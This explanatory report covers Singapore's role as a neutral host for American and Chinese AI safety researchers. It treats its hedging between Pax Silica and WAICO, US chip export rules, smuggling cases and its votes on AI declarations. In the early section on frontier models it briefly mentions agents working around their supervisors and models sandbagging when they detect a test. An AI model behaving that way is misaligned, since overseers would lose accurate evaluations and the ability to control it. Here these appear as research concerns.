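# Singapore as a Neutral Convener Between American and Chinese AI Safety Researchers

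## The two AI powers, AI safety research and Singapore's part in it

Singapore, which has close ties to both the United States and China, has since 2025 acted as a convener between the two countries' AI safety researchers, meaning that it brings them together, sets the agenda and organises the drafting without ruling on the outcome. American, Chinese and other scientists met in Singapore in April 2025 and again in May 2026 for the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety (ISE), and each meeting led to a report on research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. Over 100 experts from 11 countries attended the first meeting and over 100 people from 12 countries the second, according to the Singapore government's *NAIS update*, a May 2026 review of the national AI strategy. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all sent people to the first. The exchange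 aims to speed up investment in safety research so that it keeps pace with commercial progress in AI capabilities, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the official notice of the second meeting.

Singapore builds none of the models at the centre of these discussions. Its minister for digital development conceded in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (Teo, 2026) that countries like hers "may not control the frontiers of AI development" and cannot outspend the biggest spenders. She offered Singapore as a trusted place to test and use AI, and as a host for the discussions. People may want a host because of how developers make and release AI models, and because the two main producing countries get on badly.

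### Frontier models and the work of making them safe

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, like other sources, uses "general-purpose" for models that can perform a wide range of tasks, whereas other AI systems do one. The same model can draft a letter, find the fault in a computer program and explain a chemical reaction. Companies increasingly run these models as agents, which can take actions such as sending messages, changing files or operating other software with little supervision.

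AI safety research is technical work on finding, measuring and reducing the harm AI systems can do. Some of this harm comes from people misusing AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) highlights cyber attacks and sexual abuse material as growing kinds of misuse. It also reports that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%, which helps either the software's owners or attackers, depending on who learns of the vulnerabilities first. AI systems can also cause harm through their own actions. An agent may misread an instruction and delete the wrong records, or it may work around the people who supervise it, which researchers call loss of control.

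The remedies vary as much as the harms. Engineers can filter weapons-related material out of a model's training data, or build monitors that watch an agent at work and halt it. Some projects do not involve the model at all. For example, one priority in the 2026 Consensus is to screen commercial orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person with dangerous instructions still cannot get the ingredients.

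An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For instance, Singapore's AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *About Us*. In a hypothetical example, a shop wants to test an AI agent before letting it use the shop's mailbox to answer customers. One customer writes to ask when her parcel will arrive, and the mailbox also holds other customers' addresses and card numbers. Nobody attacks the agent during the test. The tester checks its reply and the log of its actions for details the customer shouldn't see. After a few hundred such tasks, the tester can state how often the agent leaked data and in what circumstances.

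Testing gets harder as models improve. Bengio and colleagues want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested and may therefore perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. They add that developers now use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, including in safety evaluations, so the people in charge may struggle to verify that oversight.

How useful a test remains after release depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, where it can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and alter it through further training. This helps researchers and small firms, but it also lets malicious users easily remove the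 safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability. If that estimate holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will be available in a downloadable model, with removable safeguards, within about a year.

Governments have set up AI safety institutes to do some of this testing themselves. These public or publicly backed bodies test AI systems and study their risks. Some institutes and groups in this field don't have "safety" in their names. Britain's institute is called the AI Security Institute, and Singapore's runs joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

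### Why American and Chinese researchers matter most, and why meeting is hard

The United States and China make the strongest models. Scientists elsewhere do good safety research, but a finding about how to control a frontier model has little effect until the people who train such models use it, and most of those people work in these two countries. Teo listed this concentration among Singapore's worries, since a country can come to rely on systems it does not control and "cannot fully inspect".

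American laboratories have plentiful advanced chips, capital and large business customers, while Chinese firms face American export controls on the most advanced chips. In *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, Chan argues that the resulting shortage has given Chinese firms stronger reasons to use computing power efficiently, cut prices and release open-weight models. Chan calls these differences of degree, since American firms also release open-weight models and Chinese firms also try to build the most advanced ones.

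AI products cross the border in any case. Chinese models have gained ground with American companies, according to *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (The New Indian Express, September 2026). An American security team may therefore have to care how well a Shanghai laboratory tested its model. A Chinese bank has to worry about attackers who use American models, whether or not its own staff can use them.

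American and Chinese researchers have difficulty meeting in person. A Chinese scientist needs a visa for a workshop in California, an American generally needs one to work in Beijing, and either government can delay or refuse. Export controls can also limit what researchers tell each other, because they can cover technical know-how as well as hardware, and a cautious employer will tell its researchers to say less than the rules allow.

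Suspicion of theft also makes exchange harder. According to The New Indian Express, Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems, and Beijing has replied that the United States wants to suppress Chinese companies and build a monopoly. Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American developers, restrict access to their models in China. Security rules in both countries also limit what people in sensitive jobs may disclose and whom they may meet abroad, so the scientists with the most to tell each other are often the least free to do so.

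Some prominent people on each side still want cooperation, usually on terms the other side dislikes. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in a September 2026 essay that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its chip restrictions, but also that pacing the technology worldwide "will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by complaining of "fearmongering". That same week Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a security conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up a dialogue on AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought a formal agreement was close to impossible and that it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries.

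The United States and China are each gathering partners, the Americans in Pax Silica and the Chinese in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Southeast Asia has become a focus of both efforts, according to *US-China AI race* (2026), by the Singapore broadcaster CNA. Experts cited in AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) think the time in which countries can choose freely between the two may be getting shorter. Singapore is in the middle of Southeast Asia and works with both governments.

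### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats call talks between officials Track 1. In October 2026, for example, American and Chinese negotiators were discussing whether to make cooperation on AI an outcome of their leaders' next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

Only private experts take part in Track 2 talks. The classic example is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

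The ISE is a Track 1.5 forum, where officials and private experts meet. Contributors to the 2026 Consensus include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, professors from Berkeley and Tsinghua, and people from the EU AI Office, India's IT ministry and the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes.

The format affects what people can say. Officials choose their words carefully because they can commit a government, while private experts can speak more freely because they commit nobody. A mixed meeting gives up some of that freedom to include people who can take the result back to a ministry, though the ministry has no obligation to act on it.

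The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how to manage them. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, asked for it. According to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over 100 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had full discretion over the content of the latest edition, while 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to an advisory panel.

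### The Singapore bodies

The Singapore Consensus builds on what scientists know to set out what they should study next. A handful of public bodies in Singapore do the related work.

- **The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI)** is Teo's ministry, and its remit, in MDDI's *Our Purpose*, covers the infocomm, cybersecurity and media sectors as well as the government's own digital projects.
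- **The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA)** is a statutory board under MDDI that both develops and regulates the digital and media industries, supplies most of the ISE secretariat, and stands behind AI Verify, a testing toolkit whose first international pilot drew over 50 companies, Dell, Hitachi and IBM among them, according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*.
- **The AI Verify Foundation** is a not-for-profit subsidiary that IMDA wholly owns, as AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* states; it draws on programmers and companies worldwide to develop testing tools, and by May 2026, almost three years after the launch announced in PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023), it had more than 250 corporate members.
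- **The Singapore AI Safety Institute** is a partnership in which IMDA handles policy and foreign contacts, and the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) with a S$50 million public grant, leads the technical work, a role that it received in NTU Singapore's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024).
- **AI Singapore** is a national research programme that the National Research Foundation, a part of the Prime Minister's Office, launched and supports; the National University of Singapore and NTU host it, and it builds SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia, with partners that include Alibaba, Google and Amazon's cloud business.

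IMDA, the Foundation and the Safety Institute are all linked to Teo's ministry, while AI Singapore is linked to the Prime Minister's Office. The ministry that hosts the safety meetings is also responsible for growing the country's digital economy, and Teo openly linked the two, calling safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Singapore therefore has a commercial reason to host the meetings, besides an interest in better science. That commercial interest alone gives it no reason to favour Washington or Beijing.

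### Short chronology

- **May 2022:** IMDA releases AI Verify for an international pilot.
- **June 2023:** Singapore launches the AI Verify Foundation.
- **22 May 2024:** The Digital Trust Centre becomes Singapore's AI Safety Institute.
- **26 April 2025:** The first ISE meets in Singapore.
- **December 2025:** The United States launches Pax Silica, with Singapore as a founding signatory.
- **17 to 19 May 2026:** The second ISE meets in Singapore.
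- **July 2026:** WAICO formally comes into being in Shanghai.
- **November 2026:** Planned meeting of Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

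## What "neutral" means for a state with ties to both sides

People can mean different things when they call Singapore neutral. Joseph Liow, dean of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, argued in July 2026 that Singapore has "no choice" but to build on its identity as a trusted, neutral hub, according to The Business Times' *Singapore has no choice but to double down on trusted-hub status*. He meant that American and Chinese investors can both do business there. An international lawyer would mean a narrower commitment to stay out of other states' wars, and Singapore has never made that commitment.

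### Neutrality, non-alignment, hedging and the honest broker

Legal neutrality concerns war. The Hague Conventions of 1907 oblige a neutral state to stay out of the fighting and keep the warring armies from moving through its territory. If it restricts arms exports to one side, it must restrict them to the other in the same way. A few states commit to neutrality permanently, even in peacetime. The European powers recognised Switzerland's neutrality in 1815, and Austria passed a constitutional law in October 1955 under which it joins no military alliance and allows no foreign bases. Neither country promised to have no opinions or to trade equally with everyone, and Austria had a Western market economy throughout the Cold War. Their promises were narrow, but outsiders could check whether they kept them, which helped both countries host Cold War talks.

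Yugoslavia, India, Egypt and other states founded the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961 to stay out of the American and Soviet military blocs. Non-alignment is looser than permanent neutrality because a non-aligned state makes no legal promise about future wars and may side with either power on a particular question. Singapore joined the movement in 1970.

Hedging is a strategy that a state can follow without announcing it. The Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik, who has compared how Malaysia and Singapore deal with China, defines it as offsetting risks, when stakes and uncertainty are both high, by pursuing several policies whose effects counteract one another. A small state that can't tell which power will dominate its region in twenty years may let one power's navy use its ports and tie its economy to the other's, so that it has something left if either relationship goes bad. Hedging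 differs from neutrality in that the state adds ties instead of limiting them, and often gains by being vague about what it will do in a crisis, where a neutral state gains by being explicit.

An honest broker may have allies and interests of its own but treats the parties evenly in the matter at hand. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, made the phrase famous in 1878, when he offered to play that part between Russia and its rivals at the Congress of Berlin. Many Russians felt afterward that he had cheated them, so the parties' opinion of the broker matters as much as his intentions. At a scientific meeting, treating both sides evenly includes inviting them on the same terms, showing them drafts at the same time and giving their objections equal weight. A host can do all this without being formally neutral. Britain is a treaty ally of the United States, but both American and Chinese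 officials attended its Bletchley summit in 2023.

Singapore's ministers mostly talk about the country's interests. "We will refuse to choose," the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told a business conference in April 2026, according to NewsGhana's *Singapore Refuses to Choose Between US and China, Warns on Pacific Risk*. He said the government works out Singapore's long-term national interest and is prepared to say no to Washington or Beijing. He came closer to promising neutrality over the Strait of Malacca, the shipping lane beside Singapore, when he said his country would not join any attempt to close it or charge tolls there. He based this pledge on the law of the sea, which guarantees passage to every country's ships, and the pledge doesn't commit Singapore to stay out of a war.

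Prime Minister Lawrence Wong used similar reasoning on trade in November, when he urged Asia-Pacific leaders to keep the region from splitting into "competing economic blocs" (Low, 2026, *PM Wong urges Apec leaders to keep Asia-Pacific from splitting*). Where not everyone could agree, he wanted willing economies to go ahead and let others join later. On this view, a government can join a partial grouping without taking a side. Other governments may see it differently, depending on the grouping's purpose.

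### Ties to Washington

Singapore's oldest relevant tie to the United States is in defence. A 1990 memorandum lets American forces use air and naval facilities in Singapore, and the two governments renewed it in 2019 for another 15 years. The two countries have no mutual defence treaty, so neither has to fight for the other. But a state that had promised permanent neutrality, as Austria did, could hardly have signed the memorandum.

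In December 2025, Singapore signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led grouping on AI supply chains, in Washington at the Americans' invitation. MDDI (2025) stressed that the text was non-binding and that the talks were about investment and opportunities for companies. Ang (2025) pointed out that Singapore was the only Southeast Asian founder in a group made up largely of close American allies. The Philippines joined later.

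On 15 November 2026 ten participants, including Singapore, went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security, and they describe lasting economic security as shared among "aligned partners". They also reaffirm that they will cooperate in enforcing their respective policies to protect sensitive technologies from undue access, influence or control. They intend to set up five working groups, including one on the security and resilience of "super intelligence", the American government's term for AI since an executive order by Donald Trump, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. The declaration still leaves each country to make its own policies, but the word "aligned" is awkward for Singapore, whose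 government refuses to choose between the United States and China.

Singapore also depends on American companies for much of its AI industry. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Teo, the digital development minister, counts about 6,000 American companies in the country and has welcomed new activities by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run cloud services there, and the most advanced chips in its data centres come from American designers such as Nvidia. If Washington cut off the chips, Singapore could not quickly replace them with Chinese ones, because China is short of advanced chips too.

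### Ties to Beijing and the pressure over two blocs

China has for years been Singapore's largest trading partner in goods, and Singapore ranks among the largest foreign investors in China. The two governments run three flagship projects together, in Suzhou, Tianjin and Chongqing. *Chinese-U.S. Split Is Forcing Singapore to Choose Sides* (2021), a Foreign Policy essay by a scholar at a Singapore research institute, reports that 64% of Singaporeans viewed China favourably in a 2021 Pew survey, the highest share among 17 advanced economies. It also argues that Beijing was working to influence Singaporeans and pushing the island to choose.

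Singapore and China have a separate channel for AI, the Singapore–China Digital Policy Dialogue. Officials held its third round in Singapore on 22 November 2026, a week after the San Francisco Declaration and two days after Wong met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S'pore* (2026), they finished a draft guide to help companies transfer data across borders lawfully and a joint mapping of the two countries' AI frameworks, meant to support the safe and responsible use of AI. Singapore would probably not have been comparing AI rules with Beijing that week if it had simply joined the American side.

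WAICO, the Chinese-led grouping, is a harder test of Singapore's neutrality. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and 10 African states, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Nine more countries signed within a month. The founders want to coordinate AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to help developing countries build their AI abilities. Among members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), Indonesia, Malaysia, Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were founders, while Singapore, Vietnam, Thailand, Timor-Leste and the Philippines were not. *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses*, a commentary in Singapore's The Business Times, attributes the split more to different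 development needs and technology partnerships than to political alignment.

Singapore has been invited to join WAICO, the China-led AI bloc. Teo told Parliament on 9 September 2026 that the government would consider the invitation alongside its wider dealings with China and other international initiatives, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026). She added that ASEAN had no common position on WAICO or Pax Silica, and that one-to-one comparisons between such initiatives were "less meaningful" than the whole relationship with each partner. The government had apparently announced no decision by early December.

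The press has reported pressure from both capitals. The Straits Times cites a Reuters report of 16 August that the United States was preparing to tell a dozen countries that they essentially had to pick sides, and that signing up with the Chinese would exclude them from Pax Silica. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) describes a draft letter to 35 countries with much the same message. The South China Morning Post reported on 21 August that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily before WAICO's founding and offered them "exclusive privileges" for their support. These reports describe what officials planned or offered in private, and Teo did not confirm pressure from either capital in the answer that the newspaper reported.

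If the Reuters account is right, Singapore would have to give up Pax Silica to join WAICO. Leaving the invitation open lets it stay in Pax Silica and avoid the offense a refusal would cause in Beijing. This is a typical hedge, but it becomes less convincing with time. Singapore was a founding signatory of the American grouping but has had the Chinese invitation for at least three months without accepting it, and officials in Beijing may well notice the difference.

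### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, the day after Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department listed Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as posing a "higher-than-normal risk" that advanced chips would end up in China. For more than two years, companies in Singapore had been able to buy such chips for their data centres without a licence. Chinese companies, which American rules bar from buying most of these chips, could legally rent computing power from those data centres over the internet. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates such remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

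The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes the new rule's two main parts, one based on where the chips go and the other on who uses them. Exporters need an American licence to send advanced chips to any of the five countries, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and meets certain reporting requirements. They also need a licence for any data centre in the world that will give companies with Chinese headquarters or parents more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres have to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

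If a Singapore firm wants 200 chips to rent to local hospitals, its supplier needs a licence simply because the chips are going to Singapore. An American cloud company in Singapore can order the same chips without a licence if it files its reports. A Norwegian firm needs no licence to serve Norwegian hospitals, but would need one to rent 1,000 H100s to a start-up from Shanghai. The result is a two-tier market in Singapore that favours American cloud companies, as The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* observed.

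The rule took effect on 19 November. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* reports that shipments to Singapore began to stall while suppliers worked out what information they needed. It also says that some press reports claimed Nvidia was pausing or reducing deliveries, which the Singapore government called unconfirmed.

Singapore is a founding signatory of Pax Silica, Washington's own grouping, but that evidently did not exempt it. Three of the other listed countries, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, are founding members of the rival grouping, WAICO. American officials were most likely looking at where chips leak and paid little attention to which grouping each country had joined. The listing hurts Singapore's standing as a trusted partner in Washington, but it also makes it harder to argue that Washington treats Singapore as one of its own.

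American policy toward China is unsettled. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. Asked about a dispute among his officials over how hard to press China, Trump said one side wanted to be friendly and the other wanted a "blowup", and that both views were acceptable. A small state that wants to stay on good terms with Washington has to guess which side will win.

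Beijing directed its complaint at the United States. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips*. Singapore companies could still suffer if China retaliates. According to Okun and Viterale's *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Beijing has previously punished South Korean, Australian and Japanese companies for their governments' decisions. In May 2025 China's commerce ministry warned that companies that carried out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might be breaking Chinese law. A Singapore data centre that turns away a Chinese customer under the new rule could face a similar accusation.

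Ng Chee Khern argues in *What the great powers demand of Singapore* that the pressure to choose sides will come as specific demands like this one, which might all come at once in a war.

### Smuggling cases and companies that move

Singapore had been investigating chip diversion well before the rule. According to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses*, Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament in February 2025 that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls but did not condone companies using their ties to Singapore to evade them. Singapore's own export law follows multilateral regimes, including those of the UN Security Council. MPs were asking because Nvidia billed about 22% of its revenue to Singapore. Tan replied that multinational firms often pay all their bills from a regional office, and that less than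 1% of Nvidia's revenue came from goods physically delivered to Singapore.

Later that month prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would end up with the equipment. This approach treats the lie as the offence, so Singapore can punish a false declaration by someone of any nationality without enforcing American law. In practice this approach helps Washington more than Beijing, because the lies in question hide where American chips are going.

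The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, has done more damage. Singapore's police and customs began investigating it in February 2025 and, by Teo's account, learned only around June that American export officials were interested too. American officials then inspected the company in Singapore. But when Singapore asked for help tracing the servers, Supermicro, the American manufacturer, gave very little, and Singapore's home affairs ministry says the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist. Singapore gave a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information and barred her from returning. In November 2026 the press reported that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and that the United States suspected her of spying for China.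 Jensen Huang resigned, the chip rule followed within days, and a week later Washington put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist.

The American and Singaporean governments both have some grounds for complaint. American officials can point out that a company under Singapore's jurisdiction may have moved controlled chips to China. Singapore can answer that it opened its own investigation and that the Americans held back evidence. Wong has tried to repair the relationship by offering to help the US check how companies in Singapore use their chips, while repeating that Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' export controls, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The offer makes it easier for Washington to trust Singapore, but officials in Beijing may see little difference between enforcing American controls and helping American inspectors carry out checks.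 China also restricts some exports, and if it ever asked to make similar checks in Singapore, the government's response would show how even-handed its policy is.

Chinese-founded companies that move to Singapore raise the opposite problem, because neither Beijing nor Washington seems to accept that the move makes them neutral. Manus, a start-up that builds AI agents, moved its operations there from China in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for US$2 billion, but Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, claiming a say over a company that had already left. Americans are also suspicious of such moves. Okun and Viterale warn that even legitimately established firms risk being accused of "Singapore washing", or using the city to hide a Chinese connection. Both governments may apply the same doubt to a Chinese-born researcher or an AI laboratory that relocates.

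### Whether a Pax Silica founder can be neutral

Singapore's foreign policy is best described as hedging. The government gives American forces access to its bases and has signed Pax Silica, but it also builds industrial parks with China and keeps the WAICO invitation open. Singapore is not neutral in the legal sense, and its non-alignment now consists mainly of belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement and using its language. For the AI safety meetings, however, the relevant question is whether Singapore is an honest broker that treats both delegations alike. Its defence agreements matter to a visiting scientist only if they affect that treatment. Hedging gives Singapore a motive to be fair, because if it favoured one side it would lose the other and become much less useful to both. That motive lasts only as long as the government thinks fairness serves its interests.

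Some would object that no founding member of an American-led grouping can be meaningfully neutral. According to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*, Trump promotes Pax Silica as a way to secure AI and chip supply chains from China. Singapore has now also signed a text that calls for cooperation in enforcing technology controls, and China is the main target of American controls. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Singapore would keep a participant's remarks at a safety meeting from the Americans, particularly if one of the planned working groups deals with AI security.

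Singapore has taken a position on supply chains, but a defender could argue that this does not make it an unfair host. The declarations do not oblige anyone to share what scientists say, and the planned working groups concern industrial policy, supply chains and security. China's conduct supports this argument. Beijing invited Singapore to join WAICO after Singapore had signed Pax Silica. It made the same offer to the European Commission, which had also joined the American grouping, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites a Brussels news site. In November, China's ambassador in Washington said that the United States would be welcome too.

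An invitation may be an attempt at recruitment, though, so it is weak evidence that Beijing trusts the person invited to run a meeting. Attendance is better evidence. The second exchange met five months after Singapore signed Pax Silica, and people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua still contributed to its Consensus. Huawei has been under American sanctions since 2019, so its people had more reason than most to avoid a host they thought partisan. But they came before WAICO, the San Francisco Declaration and the chip rule. The two governments have since given Chinese scientists and their employers new reasons for caution, and Singapore has not yet held another exchange to test whether they still trust it as a host. Joining WAICO as well as Pax Silica would be the clearest answer to the objection, if Washington allowed it.

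## Singapore's record on rival AI declarations

Since 2023, governments have made nearly twenty joint decisions on international AI texts. Some of the texts came from the United States, some from China and most from other countries. Singapore has supported almost all of them. Its signatures and votes are better evidence of how it treats the two powers than its ministers' speeches, though some forms of support commit a government to very little.

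### Voting, co-sponsoring, endorsing and joining

Votes on the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolutions provide the clearest record. The UN publishes whether each member voted yes, voted no or abstained. Drafts on weapons go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which includes all members, and then to the full Assembly, so most of them have two sets of vote totals.

Members can also ask for a vote on a single paragraph, which shows which parts of a text a government objects to. In autumn 2025 the First Committee adopted 63 texts, 49 of them by recorded vote, and delegations asked for 160 votes on whole texts or parts of them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States voted against paragraphs 7 to 10 of a resolution on military AI and against the whole text, while China and Singapore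 voted in favor each time, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

A state co-sponsors a resolution by adding its name to the draft. This is only a small step beyond a yes vote, but nobody expects it, so a government that merely wants to avoid giving offence can vote yes without co-sponsoring. Brazil and Indonesia, for example, co-sponsored Mexico's 2025 text on AI in nuclear command systems, while Singapore voted for it without co-sponsoring. Singapore does sometimes co-sponsor texts that China or the United States opposes at least in part. In the same session it co-sponsored a Japanese text on nuclear disarmament that China voted against. It also joined China in co-sponsoring a text on a UN disarmament centre for Asia, and the United States cast the only vote against one of that text's paragraphs.

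Governments endorse a declaration outside the UN by asking the host to list them. They cannot abstain, so a missing name may mean that a state refused, was undecided or was never asked. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, for example, only ten countries and the EU issued the leaders' declaration, so we can infer little from China's absence. We can infer more from its absence from the ministers' statement, because China took part in the ministers' meeting the next day.

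Joining an organisation such as WAICO is the largest commitment, since members take on continuing duties and help run the body. In her answer to Parliament about the WAICO invitation, Teo said that whether Singapore joins any initiative depends on the initiative's objectives, the areas of common interest, how it fits with Singapore's existing work, and the country's overall interests, according to The Straits Times.

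### Why a consensus resolution reveals little

The UN General Assembly adopts a resolution without a vote if no member asks for one. In March 2024 it adopted an American-led text on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI this way, and more than 120 other states backed the text, according to eTrade for all's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China co-sponsored it. In July 2024 the Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese-led text on equal opportunities for developing countries. More than 140 states co-sponsored it, including the United States, as Razdan reported in the South China Morning Post.

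Washington and Beijing both accepted these two resolutions, but that does not show that they agreed about AI in 2024. A government may let through a text it dislikes because objecting would do it more harm than the text would, and the voting record does not show that dislike. Drafters also remove wording likely to provoke objections. Singapore's acceptance therefore shows only that it did not mind the remaining wording enough to oppose it.

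The effect is strongest where one state can block a decision. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties, makes decisions by consensus. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners said most countries supported work toward a new treaty. The members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to Alabama Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

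Consensus on civilian AI has since broken down at the UN as well. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches, and the EU objected that it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions there had begun, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The count below excludes the draft because it still has to go to the full Assembly.

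### The texts and the three governments' positions

Many of the texts are about military AI. The UN General Assembly took up that subject only in 2024, and before then governments discussed it in smaller groups outside the UN, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office. The Netherlands started one such group in 2023 with a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. There the United States launched its own Political Declaration on how armed forces should use AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024.

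In the table, "yes" means that a government endorsed a declaration or voted for a resolution, and "not endorsed" means only that its name is missing from the list.

| Date | Text | Sponsor or host | United States | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | REAIM Call to Action | Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2023, revised Nov 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | United States | Yes | Not endorsed | Yes |
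| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Britain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nov 2023 | UN vote on autonomous weapons | Austria | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Mar 2024 | UN resolution on trustworthy AI | United States | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| May 2024 | Seoul declaration and ministers' statement | South Korea and Britain | Yes | Not endorsed | Yes |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | China | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
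| Sept 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action | South Korea | Yes | Not endorsed | Yes |
| Nov 2024 | UN vote on autonomous weapons | Austria | Yes | Abstained | Yes |
| Nov 2024 | UN vote on military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | France and India | Not endorsed | Yes | Yes |
| Aug 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI | Costa Rica and Spain | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
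| Autumn 2025 | UN vote on military AI | Netherlands and South Korea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | UN vote on autonomous weapons | Austria | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | UN vote on AI in nuclear command | Mexico | No | Abstained | Yes |
| Feb 2026 | REAIM text, A Coruña | Spain | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Unclear |
| Feb 2026 | UN vote to appoint the scientific panel | UN Secretary-General's nominees | No | Yes | Unclear |
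| Feb 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sept 2026 | Call for control of frontier AI | Finland and Norway | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Yes |

Some of the entries are inferred, because UN press releases usually name only the states that opposed a text or abstained. In 2023, a resolution on autonomous weapons passed in committee by 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The UN named China among the abstainers and did not list the United States or Singapore in either group. With so many states voting, both almost certainly voted yes.

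Singapore's vote on the scientific panel can't be inferred from the count either. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. More than 70 countries cast no vote, so Singapore may have voted yes or stayed away. It is also unclear whether Singapore was among the 35 of 85 governments at the summit that endorsed the A Coruña text. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, so Singapore's choice could not have put it closer to one than the other.

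### Counting the agreements

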